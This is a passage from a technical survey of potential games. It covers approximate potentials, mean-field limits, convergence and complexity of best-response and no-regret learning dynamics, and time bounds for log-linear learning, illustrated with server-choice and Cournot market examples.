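When α = 0, P is an exact potential. If a profile maximises P, a player who deviates alone cannot raise P and so cannot gain more than α. The profile is therefore an approximate equilibrium with epsilon equal to α. If P is within δ of its maximum, epsilon becomes α + δ by the same argument.

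Any game with bounded payoffs has an α-potential if α is large enough. A constant function works, with α equal to the largest gain any agent could make. The guarantee is useful only if α is small compared with the payoffs.

Guo and colleagues construct P by adding up the agents' marginal payoffs while all choices grow in proportion from zero to their actual values. With exact symmetry, the result would not depend on the path. Otherwise, the error depends on the total asymmetry between each agent and all the others. For agents who choose numbers between 0 and 1, their bound is at most

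α ≤ ½ maxᵢ Σ_{j≠i} max |∂²(uᵢ − uⱼ)/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ|.

In the link example, each of the N − 1 terms in the sum is at most 2/N², so α is below 1/N. With 100 users, no user can gain more than 0.01 by deviating alone from the maximiser of P.

Asymmetries of order 1/N² are harmless because there are only N of them to add up, but asymmetries of order 1/N are not harmless. Suppose each user sends an amount x by day and y by night, each between 0 and 1, and night traffic delays daytime traffic but not the reverse, so that user i's payoff is −xᵢȳ. Each user has little influence on any other, yet no function P has a small error. Starting from zero, all users raise x to 1 one at a time, then raise y to 1, then lower x to 0, then lower y to 0 in the same way. The movers' gains add up to 0 − 1 + N + 0 = N − 1, while P returns to its starting value after these 4N moves. The average error per move is therefore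 at least (N − 1)/(4N), so α cannot fall much below 1/4 in a large population. The continuum version has no potential either, because more night traffic lowers the payoff from sending by day rather than sending nothing, but day traffic does not affect the payoff from sending at night.

### The limit of an alpha-potential

Guo and colleagues prove their limit theorems for dynamic games in which each agent controls its own noisy state and payoffs depend smoothly on the distribution of all agents' states and actions. The theorems also allow shocks that hit all agents at once. As N grows, the best attainable value of P/N converges to the best value of a mean-field control problem. Profiles that nearly maximise P also converge, at least along subsequences, to solutions of that problem.

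The limit problem must be stated carefully because near-maximisers may switch actions faster and faster as N grows. For example, heaters might all switch together between off and full power in ever shorter bursts. Over an hour, each heater runs half the time, as it could if half of them were on at any moment and the others off. But the total load swings between zero and full in the first case and stays at half in the second. In one of the paper's examples, confusing these two patterns changes the limiting value from 1/4 to 0 (with costs counted as negative payoffs). The limit problem therefore keeps track of which distributions of actions occur and how often.

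A second theorem shows that the total asymmetry in the finite games goes to zero if and only if the limit satisfies the usual condition for a potential mean-field game, that marginal payoffs are the slopes of a single function of the distribution. Guo and colleagues describe this as an equivalence between that condition and a vanishing α, but strictly the theorem is about the asymmetries that bound α, and α itself might be smaller than its bound. When the condition holds, profiles selected by maximising P converge to mean-field equilibria. When it fails, the control problem's solution is still an approximate mean-field equilibrium, with an error bounded by the remaining asymmetry.

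The theorem gives the condition, which used to look like a convenient assumption about infinite populations, a meaning that can be checked in a finite model. But the construction relies on each agent's state evolving independently of the others' choices. This holds for vehicles that charge at different times and respond to a common price, but not for jobs in a shared queue, where one agent's arrival changes how long another has to stay. Guo and colleagues leave games of that kind open.

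### Random games move away from potentials

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, report a result that seems to be the opposite. They list the payoff change from every deviation a player could make alone in a finite game, then split the list into two parts. The potential part contains the changes in a single function, chosen to give the best least-squares fit to the list. The remainder, the harmonic part, has gains that run in cycles. "Potentialness" is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of the two parts' sizes. It is 1 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 for matching pennies, which is similar to the game between the transmitter and the jammer.

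Bichler and colleagues then generated a million games for each combination of agents and actions, drawing every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Average potentialness fell as they added agents or actions, and the values clustered more closely around the average. The games were small because the matrices used to calculate potentialness grow exponentially with the number of agents.

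The potential part's share falls as agents are added because a single function has to fit the unrelated incentives of more agents, and counting free parameters suggests that the fall continues. With N agents and s options each, a potential has s^N − 1 free parameters, not counting an additive constant, while the payoff changes have N(s − 1)s^(N−1) independent dimensions. In games drawn this way, the potential part's share of the total squared size is on average about the ratio of the first number to the second. With two options each, that ratio is 3/4 for two agents, about 1/5 for ten and about 1/50 for a hundred.

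The two results concern different kinds of game. In a random game, one agent's switch replaces every other agent's payoffs with new random draws, however many agents there are. In the link example, a switch changes the average by at most 1/N, and the remaining asymmetry between two users is even smaller. The alpha of a random game also does not shrink as the number of agents grows. Among the game's exponentially many four-step cycles, some will have gains of nearly 1 at every step, so no function can have an error much below 1, and a constant function has an error of 1.

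Dividing all payoffs by ten divides α by ten but leaves potentialness unchanged. An engineer who wants to know how much an agent could gain by deviating needs α, while potentialness indicates how much of the game's incentives a potential can account for.

Bichler and colleagues found that potentialness in auctions and contests depends strongly on the game's structure. With two bidders, it was very low for all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids. It was much higher for first-price and second-price auctions and for contests that divide a prize in proportion to the bids, as in the link-sharing game of Altman and colleagues. Allowing finer bids gave each bidder more actions, which lowers potentialness in random games. In these auctions and contests, however, potentialness settled at a steady value because the extra payoffs came from the same rule as the old ones.

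## Do agents who adjust selfishly reach equilibrium, and how long can it take?

Agents in a finite potential game always reach an equilibrium if they switch one at a time and only when they gain, because every such switch raises the potential. Heinrich, Jang and Mungo (2023) describe the order of turns as essentially irrelevant to whether potential games converge, although it matters in games in general (*Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*). The order can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach and how long they take.

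Agents normally need some coordination to take turns. Durand, Garin and Gaujal, in *Efficiency of Best Response Dynamics with High Playing Rates in Potential Games*, instead have each agent start revising at random times set by its own clock, so two agents almost never start at the same instant. If computing a best response takes a while, revisions can still overlap, and then the potential may fall.

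### When everyone moves at once

If all 100 users of the two servers start on B and revise their choices simultaneously, they switch to A and back forever, like the full-step guesses in the mean-field algorithm. Each user leaves B because they would wait only 0.01 on A if they switched alone, but all 100 switch at once.

If only a random tenth of a large population revises in each round, the swings become smaller but don't disappear. The share on A rises from 0 to 0.1, then 0.19, and so on until it passes 3/4. It then keeps moving between about 0.675 and 0.775, because the best response switches servers at 3/4 and the share overshoots that point when a fixed fraction of users revises each round. Shrinking the steps over time removes the remaining oscillation, as in the mean-field algorithm.

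In the linear Cournot game, best responses change smoothly, but simultaneous moves can still go wrong. As long as it lies within the permitted range, agent i's best response to the others' outputs is

xᵢ = (a − c)/(2b) − ½ Σ_{j≠i} xⱼ.

Let the vector e contain the agents' deviations from their equilibrium outputs. If everyone plays a best response at once, the deviations in the next round are Me, where

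M = −½(J − I),

Here I is the identity matrix and J is the all-ones matrix. M multiplies the deviations by −(N − 1)/2 if all agents deviate by the same amount, and by 1/2 if the deviations add up to zero.

With two agents, the multipliers are −1/2 and 1/2, so outputs converge to the equilibrium. With three, the first multiplier is −1, so total output overshoots the equilibrium by as much as it previously fell short, and the cycle never ends. With more than three, the overshoot grows every round. The potential is strictly concave in all these cases. Letting the market grow with the number of suppliers does not restore convergence, because it changes only b, which does not appear in M.

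For example, let b = 1 and a − c = 10, so that four suppliers each produce 2 at the equilibrium. If each starts at 2.1, each produces 1.85, 2.225 and 1.6625 in the next three rounds. After nine rounds all four produce nothing, and from then on they alternate between 5 and 0. A supplier moving alone from 0 to 5 would raise the potential by 25. Four such gains total 100, but the potential also contains a term −xᵢxⱼ for each of the six pairs of suppliers, and these subtract 150. The joint move therefore lowers the potential by 50.

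If the suppliers take turns, their outputs converge for any N, because each move maximises the potential given the other outputs. With three suppliers who start at zero, the outputs are 5, 2.5 and 1.25 after the first round. After the third round they are about 2.58, 2.70 and 2.36, close to the equilibrium of 2.5 each.

Partial steps also restore convergence. Suppose all agents move at once, but each goes only a fraction θ of the way to its best response. The two multipliers become 1 − θ(N + 1)/2 and 1 − θ/2. Both lie strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when θ is positive and less than 4/(N + 1). The fastest guaranteed convergence comes from θ = 4/(N + 2), which makes the multipliers equal in size:

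| Agents | θ must be below | Best θ | Rounds to shrink any deviation 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.364 | 0.333 | 38 |
| 100 | 0.0396 | 0.0392 | 349 |
| 1,000 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 | 3,458 |

The number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to N. Agents must take small steps to keep total output stable, but small steps are slow to remove differences between individual agents, because the potential curves much less in those directions.

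The same limit on θ follows from a general rule for gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves in the direction in which a function rises most steeply. A partial best response changes xᵢ by θ/(2b) times the slope of the potential, so it is a gradient step of size θ/(2b). Gradient ascent on a strictly concave quadratic function converges if the step size is below 2/L, where L is the function's sharpest curvature. Here L = b(N + 1), which gives θ < 4/(N + 1).

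### Gradual adjustment in a population

In a population game, agents can adjust so gradually that only a tiny share of them moves at any moment. Sandholm proved that a wide class of such processes converges if the game has a potential f. Let Vᵢ(x) be the rate at which the share of option i changes when the shares are x. The main condition, positive correlation, is that

Σᵢ Vᵢ(x)Fᵢ(x) > 0 whenever the shares are changing.

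This means that, on balance, agents move towards options with higher payoffs. Since the payoffs Fᵢ are the slopes of f, the sum is also the rate at which f changes, so f rises as long as the shares are changing. This rules out cycles and chaos. A second condition, noncomplacency, requires that the shares stop changing only at an equilibrium. If V also varies smoothly enough with x, every path converges to the set of equilibria.

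One process that meets all these conditions is the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics, in which agents switch only to options with above-average payoffs, and favour those that exceed the average by more. For the two servers, when the share m on A is below 3/4, this rule gives

dm/dt = (1 − m)²(3/2 − 2m).

The share rises quickly at first and slows as it approaches 3/4. The replicator dynamics, a standard model of imitation, satisfies positive correlation but not noncomplacency. If all users are on server B, nobody is on A to imitate, so they all stay on B even though A is empty.

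Sandholm also shows that local maxima of the potential are stable, meaning that a small disturbance cannot lead the population far away. Other equilibria may be unstable, such as an even split between the two messaging services, where a slight shift toward one makes it more attractive and draws in the rest.

The theorem does not limit how long convergence takes. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) credits Swenson, Murray and Kar with showing that best-response dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium at an exponential rate in almost every finite potential game. In their continuous-time model, "exponential" means that the remaining distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by a fixed proportion per unit of time. Convergence can still be very slow in particular games, because the time before this final approach can be long.

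### Pure equilibria and local search

Computer scientists use the class PLS ("polynomial local search") to study how long finding an equilibrium can take in the worst case. A problem in PLS has a finite set of candidate solutions, each with a score and a set of neighbours. For any candidate, one can quickly compute the score and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. The task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. Such a candidate always exists, but a search that repeatedly moves to a better neighbour may pass through exponentially many candidates.

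Finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is a local search problem. The candidates are the strategy profiles, the score is Rosenthal's potential, and the neighbours of a profile are those that one agent can reach by switching strategy. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that the problem is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PLS. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for PLS-complete problems.

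Their simplest construction starts from a colouring problem. Each agent chooses red or blue and belongs to several groups of three. A group with weight w incurs a penalty of w if all three members choose the same colour. The corresponding congestion game has a red and a blue resource for each group, and each agent uses the resources of its chosen colour in all its groups. A resource causes no delay with one or two users and a delay of w with three. The sum in Rosenthal's formula then equals the total penalty, so an equilibrium is a colouring that no single change of colour can improve. Finding such a colouring was already known to be PLS-complete.

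The construction also shows that in some congestion games, every sequence of improving switches from a certain starting profile to any equilibrium is exponentially long, no matter which agent moves at each step. An algorithm might still find an equilibrium quickly without following such a sequence, which is why PLS-completeness is a separate result.

On road networks, the problem remains PLS-complete if drivers have different origins and destinations. If they all share one origin and one destination, and delays never fall as traffic grows, Fabrikant and colleagues find an equilibrium in polynomial time. They replace each link with N parallel copies that can carry one driver each. The first copy has the link's delay with one driver, the second its delay with two, and so on. A standard algorithm then routes N drivers through the network so that the sum of the delays on the copies they use is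 as small as possible. It fills each link's lower-delay copies first, so this sum equals the one in Rosenthal's formula, and minimising it gives an equilibrium.

For the two servers with four users, the copies of A cost 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and those of B cost 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 3/2. The four cheapest copies are the first three of A and the first of B. Their total cost is 2.25, and they correspond to the equilibrium with three users on A.

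A similar result holds for symmetric matroid congestion games, which include games where every agent picks any k of the available servers. In *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games*, Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) show that one can even find a pure perfect equilibrium in polynomial time in both types of game. Roughly, an equilibrium is perfect if it remains reasonable when every agent occasionally chooses an option by mistake. They also construct games in which best responses reach a Nash equilibrium quickly but take exponentially long to reach a perfect one, and games in which the reverse is true. Allowing for small mistakes can therefore make convergence much slower or much faster.

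Accepting an approximate equilibrium can also help. *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games*, by Fotakis, Kandiros and colleagues, reports that if delays are affine, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a profile from which no agent can reduce its cost by more than a constant factor, even if agents differ in size. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that getting close to the optimal potential is not enough. A small error in a large total may still leave one agent with a large gain relative to its own cost.

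### Randomised equilibria and the continuum

Equilibria might be easier to find if agents can randomise, because they can then adjust their probabilities in small steps. Nash's theorem also provides a second guarantee that an equilibrium exists, using a fixed-point argument that does not need a potential. Computer scientists group search problems with this kind of guarantee in a class called PPAD. Finding a possibly randomised equilibrium of a congestion game belongs to both PLS and PPAD.

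Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* that the problems that belong to both classes are exactly those in CLS (continuous local search). They also showed that CLS consists of the problems one can solve by following the slope of a smooth function on a bounded region, down for costs (gradient descent) or up for payoffs (gradient ascent), until the function stops improving. However, gradient descent may need exponentially many steps to reach very high precision.

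Babichenko and Rubinstein then proved, in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (2020), that finding a randomised equilibrium of a congestion game is CLS-complete. Their proof uses interactions among five players, and the resources need not form a road network. The September 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues covers road games with delays proportional to traffic, and it uses games in which agents interact only in pairs.

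One step of that proof shows how delays of this kind can approximate constant ones. To give a link a nearly constant delay z, the construction adds K drivers whose only route is that link and sets its delay to z/(K + 1) per driver. One additional driver then waits exactly z, and a few more change the delay very little. The proof uses K = 16N³, where N is the number of players in the game that the construction imitates.

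These hardness results concern exact equilibria, or approximations whose error is exponentially small. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that following the slope of the potential takes polynomial time if the error ε shrinks only like a power of 1/N. The number of steps is polynomial in 1/ε, so each further decimal place of accuracy multiplies the work by some factor. Three correct places may be easy to obtain, but a hundred may be out of reach.

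Finding an equilibrium is much easier in the continuum version of the road game. Beckmann's potential is concave when delays never fall as traffic grows, so convex optimisation can find an equilibrium efficiently, even with many origins and destinations, and to very high precision if the delay functions are suitable. With individual drivers, finding an equilibrium on the same kind of network can be PLS-complete, because each driver must take a single route.

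Fabrikant and colleagues also give a method for the continuum that resembles their algorithm for individual drivers. They divide the capacity of each link into small slices, assign each slice its average delay, and compute a minimum-cost flow with these delays as the costs. In the resulting flow, no route that carries at least ε of the traffic is more than ε slower than an alternative. The computing time is polynomial in the number of links, 1/ε and a bound on how steeply delays rise. If delays are smooth and a large population of small drivers randomises over routes in the same proportions as this flow, the result is also an approximate equilibrium of the finite game.

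### Learning from past payoffs

So far, agents have reacted only to the current situation, but many learning rules use the whole history of payoffs. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always choosing the single option that was best in hindsight. Under a no-regret rule, regret per round tends to zero. If all agents use such rules, their average joint behaviour approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria but need not approach a Nash equilibrium, even in a potential game.

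A leading family of no-regret rules is follow the regularised leader. The agent adds up what each option would have paid in all past rounds and then chooses probabilities x to maximise

x·(total past payoffs) − R(x)/η.

The regulariser R penalises the agent for putting all its weight on one option, and η is the learning rate. With a common choice of R, the agent picks each option with probability proportional to e raised to η times that option's total past payoff, which is the multiplicative weights rule. As η goes to infinity, the penalty disappears and the agent plays the option with the highest total past payoff, a rule called fictitious play.

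*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves that the potential never falls under this rule if η is at most 1/L, where L bounds how quickly the potential's slopes can change. This holds even if all agents update at once. But agents can stay far from equilibrium for a long time while the potential hardly rises. Suppose option 1 has a payoff of 1 and option 2 a payoff of 0 for a thousand rounds, and then the payoffs swap. Option 2's total payoff takes another thousand rounds to catch up, and until then the agent mostly plays the wrong option.

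Anagnostides and colleagues build a game in which such delays compound. Two agents with m options each receive the same payoff from a table. Most payoffs are low, but those along a spiral path through the table rise by 1 at each step, and each step requires one agent to switch options. By the time a new option becomes the best, it has a large deficit from earlier rounds. The agent keeps its old option while the new one makes up the deficit, which creates an even larger deficit for options further along the path. Reaching an approximate equilibrium can take 2^(c·m log m) rounds for some constant c > 0, even if ε shrinks only like a power of 1/m. If the agents instead took turns playing best responses to each other's current choices, they would reach the end of the spiral in about 2m moves.

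The result holds for any regulariser that treats the options alike, and for learning rates that are constant or shrink like 1/t^α with α below 1. These rules are slow because they have a long memory. In the same games, suitable forms of gradient ascent, which respond to current payoffs, reach an equilibrium with an error of order ε in on the order of 1/ε² rounds.

Fictitious play can be slower still with many agents. With n agents and two options each, the profiles are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a switch by one agent moves along an edge. Some paths through the cube, called snakes, visit a number of corners proportional to 2^n without ever returning next to an earlier part of the path. Suppose each agent's payoff is the current profile's position on such a path, or zero if the profile is off the path. At each profile on the path before the last, only one agent can gain by switching,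 and that switch leads to the next profile.

If agents start at the beginning of the path, fictitious play stays at the k-th profile for at least (k − 1)! rounds, which is about 2.4 × 10^18 rounds for the 21st profile. Since the path is exponentially long in n, the total time is doubly exponential in n. When payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this bound applies to an accuracy of about 1/2^n, so it does not show that a coarse approximation takes as long.

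Anagnostides and colleagues also prove an upper bound on convergence time for any no-regret rule if agents take turns and are lazy, meaning that each agent changes its strategy only if the new one would raise its current payoff by at least ε. Each change then raises the potential by at least ε, so the number of changes is at most of order 1/ε. The time between changes can grow, but only by a limited factor. For a fixed game, the agents reach an equilibrium with an error of order ε within e^(C/ε²) rounds, for some constant C, so halving ε multiplies the exponent by four.

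### Random potential games

Worst-case games like the spiral are carefully constructed, so they are weak evidence of how long agents usually take. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies games in which the potential of each profile is drawn independently at random.

A step in the proof shows why turn-taking is fast in such games. Suppose two agents have m options each, where m is large. After the first agent's best response, the potential is the highest of about m draws. The second agent compares it with about m new draws, so the chance of finding something better is about 1/2. If the second agent switches, the potential is now the highest of about 2m draws, and the chance that the first agent can improve on it is about 1/3. The next chance is about 1/4, and so on. The probability of at least five further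 switches is therefore about 1 in 720.

If the two agents move simultaneously, they usually fail to reach an equilibrium. Agent 1's choice in round 1 responds to agent 2's choice in round 0, agent 2's choice in round 2 responds to agent 1's choice in round 1, and so on. The remaining choices form a second sequence in the same way. Each sequence quickly settles at an equilibrium, but usually not the same one. The agents then alternate between two pairs of choices, each combining one agent's choice from one equilibrium with the other agent's choice from the other. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for large enough m, the agents enter this two-step cycle within 16 rounds with probability at least 99%. They suggest that a small random disturbance to the agents' choices would break the cycle.

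With three agents, the process no longer splits into two sequences. In simulations with 50 options per agent, simultaneous best responses reached an equilibrium with high probability, as they did with four agents. The results also held when payoffs were highly correlated but not identical. At correlations of 0.9 or more, three agents consistently converged in under 100 rounds. Softmax policy gradient, in which agents gradually shift probability towards better options, often needed several thousand rounds. It reached equilibria with slightly higher payoffs but took roughly a thousand times as long.

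There is no proof yet for three or more agents, and the simulations covered at most four. Their results also don't apply directly to shared resources, because knowing one agent's best option in a random potential game doesn't help predict another's, whereas users who see the same empty server all want to move there. In the Cournot game, adding agents makes simultaneous best responses less stable.

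Selfish adjustment reaches equilibrium less reliably in random games, which need not have a potential. Only about 63% of them (a fraction 1 − 1/e) have a pure equilibrium when the number of agents or options is large. Bichler and colleagues simulated a learning algorithm on random games with at least one strict pure equilibrium, in which every agent would lose by switching alone. The algorithm was more likely to reach equilibrium in games with higher potentialness. Since average potentialness falls as random games gain agents, these results give little reason to expect convergence in large games without special structure.

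## When does the work grow only in proportion to the number of agents?

Linear growth needs extra assumptions, because no known method is fast on every potential game. It can come from a potential whose curvature stays well behaved as agents join, from agents who fall into a few interchangeable types, or from a population so large that each agent can plan against the population's distribution. The quantity that grows linearly differs between these cases, and a method described as linear can still need a quadratic number of steps or have an enormous constant factor.

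### Curvature that does not depend on N

Take the Cournot market in which the price depends on average output, and give each agent the additional cost κxᵢ²/2. Agent i's marginal payoff is

a − c − (b/N)(xᵢ + Q) − κxᵢ,

where Q is total output. The potential has a curvature of L = κ + b + b/N when all agents change output together, and of μ = κ + b/N when their changes add up to zero. The ratio of the two is

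L/μ = 1 + b/(κ + b/N) < (b + κ)/κ,

so it has a ceiling that does not depend on N. With κ = 0 the ratio is N + 1.

This ratio determines how many steps gradient ascent takes. With a step size of 2/(L + μ), each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most (L − μ)/(L + μ). For b = κ = 1 and N = 100, this factor is 100/302, or about 0.33, and without the own cost it is 100/102, or about 0.98. The table shows how many steps guarantee a millionfold reduction in the distance:

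| Agents | Steps, κ = 0 | Agent updates, κ = 0 | Steps, κ = b | Agent updates, κ = b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 760 | 12 | 120 |
| 100 | 698 | 69,800 | 13 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 6,915 | 6,915,000 | 13 | 13,000 |

The number of agent updates is proportional to N with the own-cost term and roughly to N² without it. Each update takes a fixed amount of arithmetic because an agent only needs its own output and the total. A coordinator can collect N reports, add them up and broadcast the sum, so the number of messages per step is also proportional to N. If every pair of agents affected each other differently, a single step could take on the order of N² operations, and the total work would be quadratic even if the number of steps stayed at 13.

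The same guarantee holds for non-quadratic potentials whose curvature stays between μ and L everywhere. But the example relies on both a price slope of b/N and an own cost that is large enough compared with b. If the price slope were b, an own cost of κ = b would only reduce the ratio from 101 to 51 for 100 agents, and the ratio would still grow with N. If the price slope is b/N but κ is only b/100, the number of steps levels off only at about 698.

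The slow case is less of a problem if only payoffs matter. Without the own cost, a single gradient step of size 1/L brings total output exactly to its equilibrium value if no agent hits a limit. The remaining steps correct differences between individual agents, which hardly affect payoffs in a large market. Reaching an approximate equilibrium can therefore take one step even when predicting each agent's output accurately takes hundreds.

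A similar result holds without a potential. Nekouei, Alpcan and Nair (2017), in *Nash Equilibrium Approximation under Communication and Computation Constraints in Large-Scale Non-cooperative Games*, study agents whose payoffs depend on their own action, the average of the others' actions and a personal parameter. They assume that a one-unit change in this average changes an agent's best response by at most some constant below 1. If all agents play best responses at once, the largest error of any agent is multiplied by at most that constant each round, however many agents there are.

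In the Cournot market with κ = 2b, each round multiplies the error by about 1/2, so 20 rounds reduce it by a factor of about a million. With κ = b, the multiplier approaches 1 as N grows. For 100 agents it is 0.97, and full best responses take 463 rounds, compared with 13 gradient steps.

### Log-linear learning

A potential with several peaks raises a different problem, because agents who only accept improvements may stop at a low one. Log-linear learning lets them make occasional mistakes. Agents revise one at a time in random order, and the agent whose turn it is picks option aᵢ with probability proportional to

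e^(β uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)).

The parameter β measures how sensitive the agent is to payoffs. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always plays a best response.

In the long run, agents who follow this rule spend a share of time at each profile a proportional to e^(βP(a)), where P is an exact potential. If two profiles a and b differ only in agent i's choice, agent i is equally likely to get a turn at either, so the chance of moving from a to b, divided by the chance of moving back, is e^(β(uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a))). This equals e^(β(P(b) − P(a))), because the change in P equals the change in agent i's payoff. When time shares are proportional to e^(βP), moves between every such pair are therefore equally frequent in both directions. As β grows, the agents spend nearly all their time at profiles that maximise P.

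However, a high β also makes it harder to leave a poor equilibrium. In the earlier example of two investors, the potential is 1/4 if both invest, 0 if one does and 3/4 if neither does. With β = 10, they spend about 99% of the time in the long run with neither investing. If both start out investing, an investor who gets a turn pulls out with probability 7.6%, even though this lowers their payoff by 1/4. With β = 40, they would spend almost all their time at the maximum in the long run, but the probability of pulling out falls to about 1 in 22,000.

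With a concave potential there is no such trap. Suppose each user of the two servers revises once a second on average. In a large population, the share m on server A changes at the rate

dm/dt = 1/(1 + e^(−β(3/2 − 2m))) − m.

The fraction is the probability that a revising user picks A. It falls as m rises, so the distance from the resting point shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). The resting point is about 0.706 with β = 10 and about 0.745 with β = 100, close to the equilibrium of 0.75. If everyone starts on B, the average path comes within 0.001 of the resting point in under seven seconds for any large N. A thousand users make at most about 7,000 revisions in that time, and the number of revisions grows in proportion to N while the time stays constant.

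Shah and Shin (2010), in *Dynamics in Congestion Games*, show that the dynamics can be much slower when the potential has several peaks. They study interchangeable agents and write the potential as a function φ of the shares choosing each option, scaled so that it stays bounded as N grows. One agent's switch then typically changes φ by an amount of order 1/N. The long-run probability of a given set of shares is proportional to e^(βφ) times the number of profiles that produce those shares.

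This second factor favours even splits. For 100 agents with two options, about 10^29 profiles have 50 agents on each option, and only one has everybody on the first. If β grows more slowly than N, the even split dominates in a large population, whatever the payoffs. Shah and Shin therefore need β to be at least proportional to N, and they construct a two-option game in which agents with such a β take a time exponential in N to reach the highest peak. (For payoffs in ordinary units such as seconds of delay, a β proportional to N here corresponds to a fixed sensitivity per second, so this describes quite ordinary agents.)

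### Faster clocks for rare choices

Shah and Shin change only how often agents revise. Each agent revises at a rate inversely proportional to the number of agents who share its current option. With 75 users on server A and 25 on B, a user on B revises three times as often as a user on A, so the two groups revise at the same total rate. This cancels the advantage of even splits, so the long-run probability of a set of shares is proportional to e^(βφ) alone, and β no longer has to grow with N. The agents must know how many others share their option.

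*Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) extends this method to m types of agent. Agents of the same type have the same options, and each agent's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many agents of each type choose each option. Each agent adjusts its clock according to the number of agents of its own type who share its choice.

When agents have different types, some equilibria can be suboptimal. Suppose half of the N agents can use resource 1 or 2, and the other half can use resource 2 or 3. With k users, resource 1 is worth 2k, resource 2 is worth the smaller of 3k and 3N/2, and resource 3 is worth k. Each agent receives what it adds to the total. At the best equilibrium, the first group uses resource 1 and the second uses resource 2, for a total of 5N/2. If the first group uses resource 2 and the second uses resource 3, the total is only 2N,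 but this is also an equilibrium because no agent gains by moving. If every agent could use every resource, all equilibria would put half the agents on resource 1 and half on resource 2, which is optimal.

For the theorem, φ lies between 0 and 1, and a change in the shares changes φ by at most λ times the sum of the absolute changes. If β is large enough, the expected potential is within ε of its maximum after a time of order

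e^(3β) · N · (log log N + log β + 2 log(1/ε)),

multiplied by a constant that depends on the numbers of types and options and the speed of the clocks. The required β does not depend on N. The factor log log N hardly matters, since it is about 1.5 for a hundred agents and 2.6 for a million. For a fixed number of types, the time is therefore almost proportional to N.

The number of revisions grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, N. The clocks produce on the order of N revisions a second, so a time of N log log N contains about N² log log N revisions. Borowski and Marden's Appendix B gives the process an overall clock rate proportional to N, and their proof uses a lower bound of order 1/N² on the rate per tick at which the process approaches its long-run distribution. Together with the log log N factor, this bound gives the same count of N² log log N ticks. With ten times as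 many agents, the guaranteed time is a little over ten times as long and contains a little over a hundred times as many revisions.

The square appears because revising agents choose almost at random. One agent's switch changes φ by at most 2λ/N, so with λ = 1, N = 10,000 and β = 203, an agent with two options picks the better one at most 51% of the time. The number of agents on an option therefore changes much like a random walk with a slight drift, and a random walk takes on the order of N² steps to cover a distance of N.

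For the same reason, the theorem is of little use for establishing approximate equilibrium. With λ = 1 and 100 agents, no agent can gain more than 0.02 in the units of φ by changing its action, so every profile is an approximate equilibrium with epsilon = 0.02. The theorem is useful because it shows that the agents get close to the maximum of the potential, which matters when a designer has chosen payoffs so that the potential equals total welfare.

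### How large is the constant?

Take the simplest case, with one type, two options, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The theorem then requires

β ≥ (4/0.1) · log(16/0.1) ≈ 203,

and e^(3β) is about 3 × 10^264. With two types and three resources, the required β rises to about 988. A bound of this size establishes how the time grows with N but cannot predict how long any real system would take.

Much smaller values of β can be enough. For example, if φ is the share of agents on option 1, the long-run average of φ is within 0.1 of its maximum at β = 10, whatever the number of agents. But even at β = 10, e^(3β) is about 10^13, so the bound is still far too loose to use.

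Borowski and Marden also find that smaller values often work in tests. In simulations with two types, three resources and 30 to 100 agents, the average time to get near the target welfare was between two and four times N log log N. In another test, with 5 to 15 options per agent, the time grew roughly linearly with the number of agents but faster than linearly with the number of options.

A third test had 14 agents whose choices mattered and a group of idle agents with only one option. The table shows the expected number of revisions needed to reach a near-maximal welfare:

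| Idle agents | Ordinary log-linear learning | Shah and Shin's clocks | Borowski and Marden's clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,430 | 1,325 | 743 |
| 50 | 40,250 | 3,342 | 743 |
| 500 | 323,277 | 15,550 | 743 |

Idle agents take most of the turns under the ordinary rule, whereas the size of the idle group does not affect how often the others revise under Borowski and Marden's rule. Their rule is not always faster, however. When one strong sensor, five moderate ones and a varying number of weak ones had to cover four targets, the ordinary rule was faster with few weak sensors and slower with many.

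Another theorem allows agents to join and leave. The time stays roughly linear in the initial number of agents if at most one agent arrives or departs in any interval of a certain length. This length does not depend on N, so the permitted rate of arrivals and departures is the same for a thousand agents as for a million. The condition eventually fails in a network whose arrival rate grows with its size.

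The expression N log log N also appears in *The speed of convergence in congestion games under best-response dynamics* (2012), where it counts moves instead of time. In congestion games with linear delays, on the order of N log log N best responses are necessary and sufficient to bring the agents' total delay within a constant factor of the minimum. The agents may not have reached an equilibrium by then, and doing so may still take exponentially many moves.

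### Without interchangeable agents

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, prove a time bound for log-linear learning that covers all finite potential games in which agents have the same number of options, A, which must be at least four. The number of revisions is at most of order

N² A⁵ e^(4β) · (log log A^N + log β + 2 log(4/ε)),

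where β must be about log(A^N/ε) divided by ε or by Δ, whichever is larger. Here Δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest values of the potential, which again lies between 0 and 1. Since log A^N = N log A, β grows in proportion to N, and e^(4β) grows exponentially.

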